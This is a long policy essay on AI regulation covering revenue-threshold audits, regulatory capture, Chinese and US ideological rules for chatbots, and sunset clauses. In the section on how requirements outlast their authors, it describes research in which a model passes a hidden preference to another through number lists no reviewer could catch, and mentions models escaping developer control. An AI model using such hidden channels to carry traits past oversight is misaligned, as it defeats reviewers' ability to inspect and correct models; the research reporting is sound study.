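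### What a $5 million audit costs

An audit that costs every company the same amount takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If the audit costs $5 million a year, it takes 10% of revenue from a start-up with revenue of $50 million, 1% from a company with $500 million, and 0.01% from one with $50 billion.

SB 315 changes this result because its audit duty applies only to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

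| Yearly revenue | Cost if every firm needs an audit | Cost under SB 315's revenue line |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | None |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The exemption removes start-ups' disadvantage, but the heaviest burden now falls on companies just above the threshold. These medium-sized firms may be the most likely to challenge the leaders soon.

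A company that crosses the line takes on the whole $5 million at once. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $25 million in revenue to pay for the audit. A company that doubles its revenue every year would grow by that much in less than a month, so it would have little reason to stay below the line. A company growing 5% a year would need a full year, and might decide that crossing was not worth it.

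The Illinois General Assembly also counted the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a large company cannot escape the audit by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. A start-up that takes money from a large company keeps its exemption as long as the investor does not control it. Smaller developers that train a model above 10²⁶ operations must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

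The penalties are also small compared with the cost of the audit in this example. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer could therefore save money by skipping the audit, unless the state found several violations or the company's reputation suffered. Fines this small would do little to keep a challenger out, and they might not make the leading firms comply.

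The exemption could protect fewer challengers as the industry grows. In May 2026, Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁶ operations included models from only two companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Some of these may come from newer companies. The Act does not automatically adjust its compute or revenue thresholds.

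### First in the market, first in politics

Leading firms could also gain by influencing which technology regulation favours. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), adds a political side to Collingridge's dilemma. While policymakers are still learning what harm a technology does, the industry gains political power, which it may use to block rules that policymakers later find they need.

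The first companies in the market are also the first to gain political influence. If a later company threatens to overtake them with a different technical approach, the early companies can lobby for standards that favour their own approach. Later companies expect this, so they copy the established approach and try to win with a better version of it. The industry then keeps whichever approach came first, and nobody finds out whether another would have worked better. Callander considers this worse than ordinary path dependence, in which companies at least get better at using the technology they adopted.

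The argument assumes that people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it widely. Otherwise, policymakers could study those harms in a laboratory before the industry grew. The argument also assumes that growth brings political power, which Callander expects to depend on how many voters are connected to the industry, where they live, how much money the industry has and how sympathetic the public is. Organised groups must matter more than general public opinion. Finally, early companies must be able to obtain standards that block a rival approach, and later companies must anticipate this.

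Callander offers no data to test these assumptions. He mentions that the cryptocurrency industry became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. This shows how quickly a new industry can turn wealth into political spending, but not that early cryptocurrency companies used their influence to block a rival technology.

So far, compute thresholds run counter to Callander's prediction about technology. A company that invents a method that needs much less training compute would be exempt from SB 315, while companies that rely on huge training runs would have to comply. Audit standards could have the opposite effect. If auditors come to expect tests designed for large language models, a company with a very different kind of system might struggle to pass, even if its system were safer.

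Callander's argument also complicates the case for keeping options open by waiting. Legislators who wait keep the legal power to regulate but may lose the political strength to use it. He suggests giving responsibility for AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes too powerful, though he acknowledges that the industry might capture the agency. The agency's independence would also make it harder for legislators to correct it if its first approach turned out to be wrong. He also suggests separating the parts of the industry that have the most money from those with many jobs and public sympathy, so that no company has everything it needs to dominate politics.

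### Has the AI industry captured its regulators?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI fits this description well, so there is a risk of capture, but this does not show that it has happened.

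Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of these doubted that it was a serious concern. One thought it did not apply to "billion-dollar training runs". The hypothetical $5 million audit would add only 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

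Most experts in a small study, done before any rules for general-purpose AI were in force, did not think that the industry had already captured US policy. One expert said that AI companies had not yet commercialised their products and so were not trying to use regulation to keep out competitors. That argument is now out of date, since by 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI and xAI were projecting revenues in the billions.

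Lobbying records show that companies have a great deal of access to policymakers. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of that year's total. One interviewee said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. But access does not always favour incumbents. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral, then a start-up he was involved with.

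Companies might also influence regulators through public consultations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than those from businesses. One would expect the opposite if companies were using technical information to overwhelm regulators. The paper therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators.

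This study measures what people submitted, not which comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. A company may not need many citations if officials already take its views seriously, and the comments contain no information about private meetings.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more worried. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), they examined 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms, such as lobbying, sponsoring research and officials moving to industry jobs. The most common justification in these articles was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape, and both are arguments for fewer rules.

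Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their totals do not measure how often capture happens. Researchers had collected 25 of the 100 articles because they concerned the subject, and the other 75 came from a search of Reuters coverage around major AI policy events. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, so the totals depend heavily on which articles were included. The two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, though they later agreed on a shared list after discussion. The study also counts breaking existing laws as a capture mechanism, so its definition covers more than influence over how governments write laws.

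Together, these studies give more reason to worry about weak rules than about rules designed to exclude competitors. Weak rules can also entrench incumbents. If a law requires only what the leading companies already do, those companies avoid the cost of improving, and new companies can cite the law as a reason to do no more.

Incumbents in other industries might also influence an AI regulator, although discussions of capture in AI usually focus on AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the interests of lawyers, media companies, schools, banks and the healthcare industry. These groups could press a central regulator to restrict AI that competes with them, which would protect established firms and professions in those fields.

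### How licensing narrowed nuclear power

Licensing may have favoured an early technology in nuclear power. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) reports that researchers in the 1950s were studying dozens of reactor types that differed widely in safety and efficiency. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules increasingly suited those designs. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, came to dominate the industry worldwide, although people at the time did not regard them as the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. Engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors.

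The Commission had good reason to prefer familiar designs. It had more evidence about how they behaved, and a mistake could have been catastrophic. But a new design could not become proven until someone built it. An AI licence that required a long record of safe operation would create the same problem.

This historical case has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the outcome licensing caused. Light-water reactors already had an advantage before 1962 because the US Navy had invested heavily in them for submarines. The government also subsidised research and insurance for nuclear companies. Licensing probably reinforced light-water reactors' existing lead, as Callander's argument would predict.

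### The case for regulating only the largest developers

Supporters of thresholds can reply that large developers create most of the risk these laws address. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control is likely to be among the most capable, and few companies can afford to train such models. It is reasonable for those companies to pay for checking them. Thresholds also protect competition more directly than imposing the same duties on every company, which would be hardest on small firms.

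If small companies learned to build dangerous models cheaply, the exemption would leave those models unaudited. Lowering the threshold would cover them but bring back the cost disadvantage for start-ups. Legislators could reduce that disadvantage by paying for small firms' audits or charging fees in proportion to revenue.

Leading AI companies often oppose regulation, which suggests that it doesn't mainly protect them. For example, they opposed the outside evaluations that New York dropped from the RAISE Act. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped set up a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

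SB 315 is a more complicated case because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2026). The bill passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. The companies may have thought that audits would make AI safer, or preferred this law to a stricter one. They may also have noticed that it would cost them very little. Any of these reasons could explain their support, so it is weak evidence of whether the law protects them.

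An Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would offer frontier developers legal protection in return for publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers that did so would not be liable for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify through an agreement with a federal agency. Companies that already test their models with the government might find such an agreement easier to get, although a newcomer could still qualify by publishing the documents.

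### Do calls to slow down serve the leaders?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace progress. Some observers saw this as an attempt by leading companies to protect themselves with rules that smaller rivals could not afford, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* (2026), an opinion column in The Indian Express. The column treats the concern as serious but argues that the case for regulation does not depend on what chief executives want.

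Whether a slowdown would help the leaders depends on its terms. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, a rival's scores 60, and both improve by 20 points a year. A two-year halt to all development would preserve the leader's 40-point advantage. A two-year ban on models that score above 100 would let the rival catch up. The leader would benefit most from a licence that only it could obtain, because it could keep improving its model while the rival could not.

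Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. The company didn't wait for its competitors, so it took on some burden before they did. This is evidence that he means what he says about the danger, but it doesn't prove that he has no commercial motive. The promise could improve Anthropic's reputation, and the company might benefit if governments later required the same access from everyone. In July, more than 1,300 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had already asked the US government to regulate AI and slow its advance. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so they also have a financial interest, but a slowdown could reduce the value of those shares.

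The column is right that a warning can be correct even if the person giving it would profit from the response. Motives matter more when the companies giving the warning also help decide where to set a threshold, which tests count and who can get a licence. A government could accept their warning and ask independent experts to work out these details, but such experts may be hard to find. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for major technology companies or received funding from them.

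## What happens when states require AI models to follow an official ideology?

A government that can order tests for dangerous abilities can also order tests of what a model tells people about politics. China requires political tests for chatbots it allows the public to use, and since July 2025 the United States has set ideological conditions on the models federal agencies buy. Such rules may be unusually hard to undo, because the ideology can end up in training data and in the models themselves, and repealing the rules does not remove it.

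### Bans, purchasing conditions and duties to uphold values

Many governments ban certain outputs and leave the rest to developers. French law prohibits Holocaust denial, for example, and in November 2025 Paris prosecutors extended an investigation of the platform X to cover denialist posts by its chatbot, Grok. India tried something broader in March 2024. After Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, the technology ministry told platforms to get permission before releasing undertested models and to prevent their AI from threatening the integrity of elections. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

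A purchasing condition applies only to companies that want to sell to the government. A company can refuse the condition and keep its other customers, although this is harder if it depends on public contracts.

A duty to uphold stated values can go further than either, since a neutral answer might violate it. It also gives officials more discretion, because someone has to decide what the values mean for a particular answer.

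### China's "core socialist values"

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users of these services to uphold core socialist values. It also prohibits content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, among other things. Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023) reported that an earlier draft required AI-generated content to "embody" those values.

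The twelve official values include patriotism, freedom, democracy and the rule of law. A developer cannot train a model to respect "democracy" without knowing what officials mean by the word, so someone had to define the values in measurable terms.

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and providers must register these services with the authorities. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set out what the assessment should cover in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard then took effect in November 2025.

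That standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks. Nine come under discrimination, and others include breaches of copyright and privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Eight come under core socialist values, and all of these are kinds of prohibited content, such as separatism, obscenity and "false and harmful information". None of the eight concerns whether a model promotes freedom or democracy. The duty to uphold these values therefore works largely as a set of bans, although the tests also require models to answer some political questions.

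### How a Chinese developer complies

Compliance starts before training, when the developer samples each proposed data source. The developer must not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means that it falls under one of the first 29 risks. A foreign news site could therefore be excluded entirely, including its sports reports, because of 6% of its articles. After collecting the data, the developer samples it again and filters whatever remains. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be acceptable.

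The developer also builds a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates monthly. An assessor draws at least 1,000 of the questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

A developer could meet that target with a model that handles politics badly. The standard requires only 50 questions for each of the eight political risks, or 400 in a bank of 2,000. A model that gave prohibited answers to half of these and made no other mistakes would fail 200 questions, or 10% of the bank. If the assessor's sample had the same mix as the bank, the model would pass.

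For the refusal test, the developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. For a general chatbot, the second set must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The developer therefore cannot pass by making the chatbot decline every political question. The chatbot has to answer questions on these topics while avoiding the prohibited content.

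After release, the developer monitors what users type, suspends those who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and reassesses the model after important updates. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials also test models themselves by asking them batches of questions.

The standard is formally only a recommendation. Its translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, think it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. But registration gives officials leverage over any company that wants to launch a chatbot, and companies can see from the standard what officials are likely to check. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, so some leading companies had a say in the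 tests that newcomers now face.

China has revised the technical requirements several times since TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), but the duty in Article 4 has stayed in place. The weekly keyword updates let developers respond to a change in the party's position without a new rule. Officials can thus change what the ideology requires within days, while the people who use the models have no comparable way to change it.

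### The American order against "woke" AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The US executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

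One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. That is a reasonable complaint about accuracy. But the order also calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no other ideology, so a company trying to be neutral between political views would be serving a customer that has already taken a side.

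The order's compliance requirements are much milder than China's and include no pass rate. A company can satisfy the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where feasible and to let companies take different approaches.

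The White House Office of Management and Budget followed in December with guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its testing, resources for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of a model's answers to pairs of political questions. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the seller pay for removing the model. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

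The wording has softened unevenly since then. OMB repeated the neutrality principle but left out "such as DEI". In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, put DEI back in a draft contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the June draft dropped the reference but became stricter. It required contractors to "ensure" that a model complied, while the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. The government could also test models against its own benchmarks without revealing them in advance.

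*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the June draft. The final clause of 28 September removed most references to the principles. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) says they were replaced with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. However, FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* notes that the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, it can charge the contractor removal costs of up to 25% of the affected order.

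The Pentagon's guidance of 20 October, by contrast, gives buyers standard contract language for both principles, and contractors have 15 business days to respond to a notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Within a month, one major federal buyer had largely abandoned the principles' vocabulary and another had made it standard in its contracts. Activity under the order has so far mostly consisted of writing such terms, so there is little evidence of what officials will treat as a violation.

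### Do models differ politically by country and language?

Models developed in different countries express different political views, although researchers find it harder to say why. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl and colleagues asked 17 models to describe more than 4,000 political figures in English and Chinese. Each model then separately rated how favourably its own description portrayed the person. This method avoids asking models directly about their politics, which often produces a refusal or a stock answer. The same model tended to judge people differently in the two languages, and Western and Chinese models disagreed about figures on opposite sides of geopolitical conflicts. Western models also differed among themselves on issues such as inclusion and inequality.

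This design does not isolate the effect of regulation. A Chinese model might favour certain figures because of legal requirements, because of its training data, or because its developers share the prevailing view. The ratings also depend on models evaluating their own responses.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested for censorship more directly by asking Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused roughly a third of them, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. Chinese models still refused more often than foreign ones when the questions were in English, where their training data was probably more varied. This suggests that developers intervened deliberately but does not prove it, because outsiders cannot inspect most of the training data.

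State influence also reaches models that no ideological rule covers. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues found large amounts of Chinese state-coordinated news in open training datasets, and commercial models could reproduce distinctive phrases from it. When they trained an open model further on state media, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favourable than after training on other Chinese text. Commercial models also answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably in Chinese than in English. The training experiment is the best evidence that state media changes a model's answers, but it used a much smaller model than the commercial ones. The evidence for commercial models is indirect because their developers keep the training data secret.

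A government can influence models without regulating them, by filling the public record in one language with its own material and restricting everything else. Repealing Article 4 would leave that material online.

### How a requirement could outlast its authors

When developers train one model on another's outputs, the new model may inherit political leanings as well as abilities. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any visible reference to owls, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from about 12%. A political preference might pass between models in a similar way, without appearing in any text that a reviewer could catch. But the effect generally disappeared when the two had different base models. This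 hidden transfer is therefore a greater risk within one company's family of models than across the industry, although a model trained on openly slanted answers can pick up the slant from any other model.

How long a slant lasts after repeal depends on how much each generation passes on. Suppose a model has a slant of 100 on some scale, and each new generation inherits 80% of the previous one's. After five generations the slant would be about 33, and it would keep fading. Now suppose that old state-approved text on the internet adds 10 points to every generation:

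next slant = 0.8 × current slant + 10

The slant would settle at 50 and stay there, even though no law still required it. Real models have no single slant that anyone could measure this precisely. The example shows only that a slant must keep being renewed to persist, and that old text could renew it without a censor.

Exported open models spread a requirement beyond the country that imposed it. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, but developers make many of the relevant choices during training, before anyone knows where the model will be used. Once others have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. CAISI was assessing a rival's systems, so its choice of narratives deserves scrutiny.

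An open model is also easier to correct than a closed one. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer censored questions. Its experts identified about 300 censored topics, which the company used to build 40,000 training prompts. This worked because the censorship was well known and the model often plainly refused to answer. Omissions in a fluent answer are harder to correct because someone must first notice them.

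The most durable effect might be on people. The American order predicts that AI will play a critical part in how people of all ages learn and get information. In *Biased AI Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss political questions with neutral or deliberately slanted models. Participants tended to move towards the model's slant, including those whose party disagreed with it. The study measured opinions immediately after short conversations, often about unfamiliar issues, so it cannot show what ten years of schooling with one model would do. But if pupils came to regard the required views as common sense, those who later wrote textbooks or labelled training data might perpetuate the ideology even without a legal duty to do so.

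### Does every model already carry values?

A defender of China's rules could reply that no model is neutral. Developers decide which questions a model refuses, which sources it relies on and how it describes contested events. If some set of values is unavoidable, a government may have a better claim to choose it than a few executives in San Francisco.

The premise is right, and Buyl and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their results. They were sceptical of regulation that tries to make models "unbiased", because people disagree about what "unbiased" means. Much of the Chinese standard also resembles the laws of democracies. Its 31 risks include age discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets, and even those listed under core socialist values include terrorism and ethnic hatred.

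The reply is weaker on who should choose the values. When several companies choose different values for their models, people can compare the models' answers, spot one company's mistakes, and switch to another model. A single required ideology makes that comparison impossible. A democratic government that required one set of values in every model would create the same problem, even if most voters shared those values at the time.

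Concentration in the AI industry complicates this defence of private choice. If almost everyone used one company's model, that company's values would face little competition either. This is a reason to protect competition between models, which a government could do without prescribing what the models say.

### What makes a requirement contestable?

A narrower requirement leaves more people outside it, and comparing them with those it covers can show what it changes. The American order covers what federal agencies buy, and OMB exempted national security systems from its guidance but encouraged agencies to apply it there too. Yet purchasing conditions can affect products for everyone. In FedScoop's *Vetting of ‘ideological bias’ in AI models in new Trump plan*, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics warned that federal buying can put significant pressure on product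 design, especially at smaller companies that depend on government customers. A company could keep its other customers' product unchanged by selling the government a separate version, but maintaining two versions costs money.

A large buyer can also badly damage a company that displeases it. In early 2026, during a dispute over limits on military uses of Anthropic's Claude, the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using the model, and GSA ended its agreement with the company, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). Other companies may remember this when an official complains about a model's answer, even though the dispute was not about the two principles.

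Published criteria let outsiders check whether officials apply a rule fairly. China has published more detail than the United States, including pass rates and minimum numbers of questions, although only developers and regulators have the individual keywords and questions. The American terms are vaguer. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose content they disliked. But precision alone does not make a rule open to challenge, since a Chinese company that can calculate whether it will pass still cannot argue publicly that the party's account of history is wrong.

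Disclosure helps outsiders too, as long as it covers the government's own demands. OMB lets agencies ask whether a seller has modified a model to comply with any government other than the US federal government, which would include American states. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that GSA's final clause covers foreign governments. The public would not learn from either provision what a company had changed to satisfy federal officials.

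Courts offer some protection in the United States. The order gives citizens no right they could enforce against the government, but a company can dispute the termination of its contract or bring a constitutional claim. Kit Walsh, also of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that the government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to punish a publisher for offering disfavored ideas elsewhere. A judge would have to decide whether a particular contract term is a purchasing choice or a punishment. Chinese courts cannot strike down national rules as unconstitutional.

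The freedom to use another model matters most in practice, because it protects people who will never read a standard or hire a lawyer. An American who distrusts a federal chatbot can ask a commercial one or a Chinese one. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, where the state also blocks many foreign sites. China's national standard also covers models that run on a user's own device, which could otherwise provide a way around these limits. It requires providers of on-device services to include a security module that checks generated content against a keyword library, which updates whenever the device connects to the network.

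## Do sunset clauses and mandatory reviews keep law revisable?

People who cannot avoid a bad rule by switching to another model have to rely on legislators to correct it, and legislators can make correction easier when they write the rule. A sunset clause ends a law or public body on a set date unless legislators renew it. A review clause leaves the law in force but requires someone to reassess it at set times. Governments have used both for decades outside AI, with mixed results.

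### How a sunset clause changes the default

A sunset clause makes supporters of a law win a vote to keep it, rather than leaving it in force until opponents win a vote to end it. This matters because any veto player can block whichever side needs the vote.

Suppose a US federal law has gone out of date, and the House, the Senate and the president each independently have a 70% chance of wanting it gone. If the law is permanent, all three must agree to repeal it, so it survives about 66% of the time. If it has reached a sunset date, all three must agree to renew it, so it survives about 3% of the time (0.3³).

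A sunset clause also endangers good laws. If each of the three has a 90% chance of supporting a law that works well, the law will almost certainly survive without a sunset clause but has only a 73% (0.9³) chance of surviving with one.

| Chance that the law survives | No sunset clause | At a sunset date |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated law | 66% | 3% |
| Good law | 99.9% | 73% |

The danger grows with each deadline, and the good law has only a 39% chance of surviving three. Sunset clauses therefore suit rules that legislators expect to become outdated, such as technical definitions, better than protections people will always need.

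Real legislators do not decide independently, and they can renew a law without examining it. How carefully they examine it depends partly on the design of the sunset clause. Frazier explains in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* that the simplest kind ends a law automatically, without a review, which suits emergency powers. Other kinds require an evaluation before the vote, and legislators can decide in advance what criteria to use, how many votes renewal needs and whether a renewed law gets another end date.

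### Fifty years of state sunset laws

Colorado passed the first American sunset law in 1976, and 36 states had some version of one by 1982, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002). Reformers hoped that regular reviews would remove agencies and rules with no demonstrable value. *Sunset Legislation in the States* reports that these laws typically set a deadline every four to twelve years. Before each one, legislative staff or state auditors usually review the agency and recommend closing it, changing it or leaving it alone.

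In Colorado, an agency can continue regulating only if the General Assembly passes a bill to allow it. Otherwise, the agency gets a year to wind up its work. The process mainly covers bodies that regulate professions and occupations, and generally leaves out the state's main departments and basic functions such as collecting taxes.

*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the Archbridge Institute, reports that enthusiasm for sunset laws had faded by the 1990s and that research on whether they work has been mixed. South Dakota had suspended its law as early as 1979, according to The Book of the States' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. A table of 2009 data from the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, lists five states that had repealed their sunset laws, one whose programme was inactive, and another ten that allowed legislators to attach sunset clauses to particular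 laws.

Texas has kept one of the most active sunset programmes. The legislature created the Sunset Advisory Commission in 1977, and its ten legislators and two members of the public review most agencies about once every 12 years. The legislature has since abolished about 40 agencies and merged about 50 others into different bodies. Most agencies survive their review, but the legislature has to pass a bill to continue them and can include corrections in it. These corrections may do more than the closures to keep rules revisable.

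The Texas timetable would be too slow for AI. An agency created in 2027 would not face its first deadline until 2039.

### Laws that Congress kept renewing

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Frazier warns of this pattern, in which legislators win over opponents by promising to review a law later, and the temporary law then becomes permanent.

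Congress repeatedly extended the other two provisions. The government used one of them, Section 215, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this in June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the provisions briefly lapsed, and Congress ended the bulk collection when it restored them. They expired again in March 2020, after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

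The same sunset clause had little effect on bulk collection before the leak and a large effect after it. A deadline makes legislators vote, but it does not give them or the public the information needed to judge the law. If companies' reports of AI incidents stayed secret, legislators could renew an AI law with just as little information.

Congress has also repeatedly renewed Section 702, a 2008 provision that lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The 2024 renewal let the surveillance continue, but it was not routine. That April, a House amendment to require a warrant before officials could search this material for Americans' messages failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years instead of the usual four or more, which set the next deadline for April 2026.

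A law's effects may also continue past its end date. A special court approves surveillance under Section 702 for a year at a time, and agencies may legally keep using an existing approval after the provision expires. A government could similarly let an AI licence run for years after the licensing law expires.

### Lapses and bargaining at the deadline

A law can expire even if a majority in one chamber wants to keep it. The federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" took effect in September 1994 and was due to end after ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another bill, but that bill failed. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban expired that September.

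Ten years was also too short for a clear test of whether the ban worked. A 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department concluded that renewing it would probably have a small effect on gun violence at best. But the law had let people keep weapons and large magazines made before the ban, and these were still plentiful, so its full effect might have taken longer to appear.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave legal protection to companies that shared information about cyber threats. Despite support from both parties, it expired on 30 September 2025, just before a budget dispute shut down the federal government. Congress revived it in November in the law that reopened the government, but only until 30 January 2026. For six weeks, companies did not know whether the protection would return, and they then had another deadline less than three months away.

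In 2019, Texas legislators failed to pass a bill to continue the State Board of Plumbing Examiners. The governor kept the board open by using emergency powers tied to Hurricane Harvey, which had struck the state two years earlier. Colorado's one-year wind-up period reduces the harm from such mistakes by giving legislators time to pass the missing bill.

Deadlines also give bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal. In 2017 the Texas lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill that would have kept several agencies running, including the one that licenses doctors. He wanted to force a special session on unrelated matters, including a bill to restrict which public toilets transgender people could use. He got the session, and legislators renewed the agencies but did not pass the toilet bill.

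An AI company could use a deadline in the same way. If an audit law were about to expire, the company's allies in the legislature could demand weaker audits in exchange for renewing it. They could let the law expire by withholding their votes, whereas they would need a majority to weaken a permanent law.

### An AI law with an end date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act is a rare AI law with a sunset clause. It took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to expire a year later. The Act required some businesses to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI, and it created a state office to study AI policy. In 2025 legislators extended the law to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure requirement, so that professionals such as therapists had to disclose AI use without being asked only in high-risk interactions.

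The sunset clause worked nearly as it should, because legislators corrected the law when they renewed it. But the law was cheap to comply with and had few determined opponents, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to an expensive rule for frontier models.

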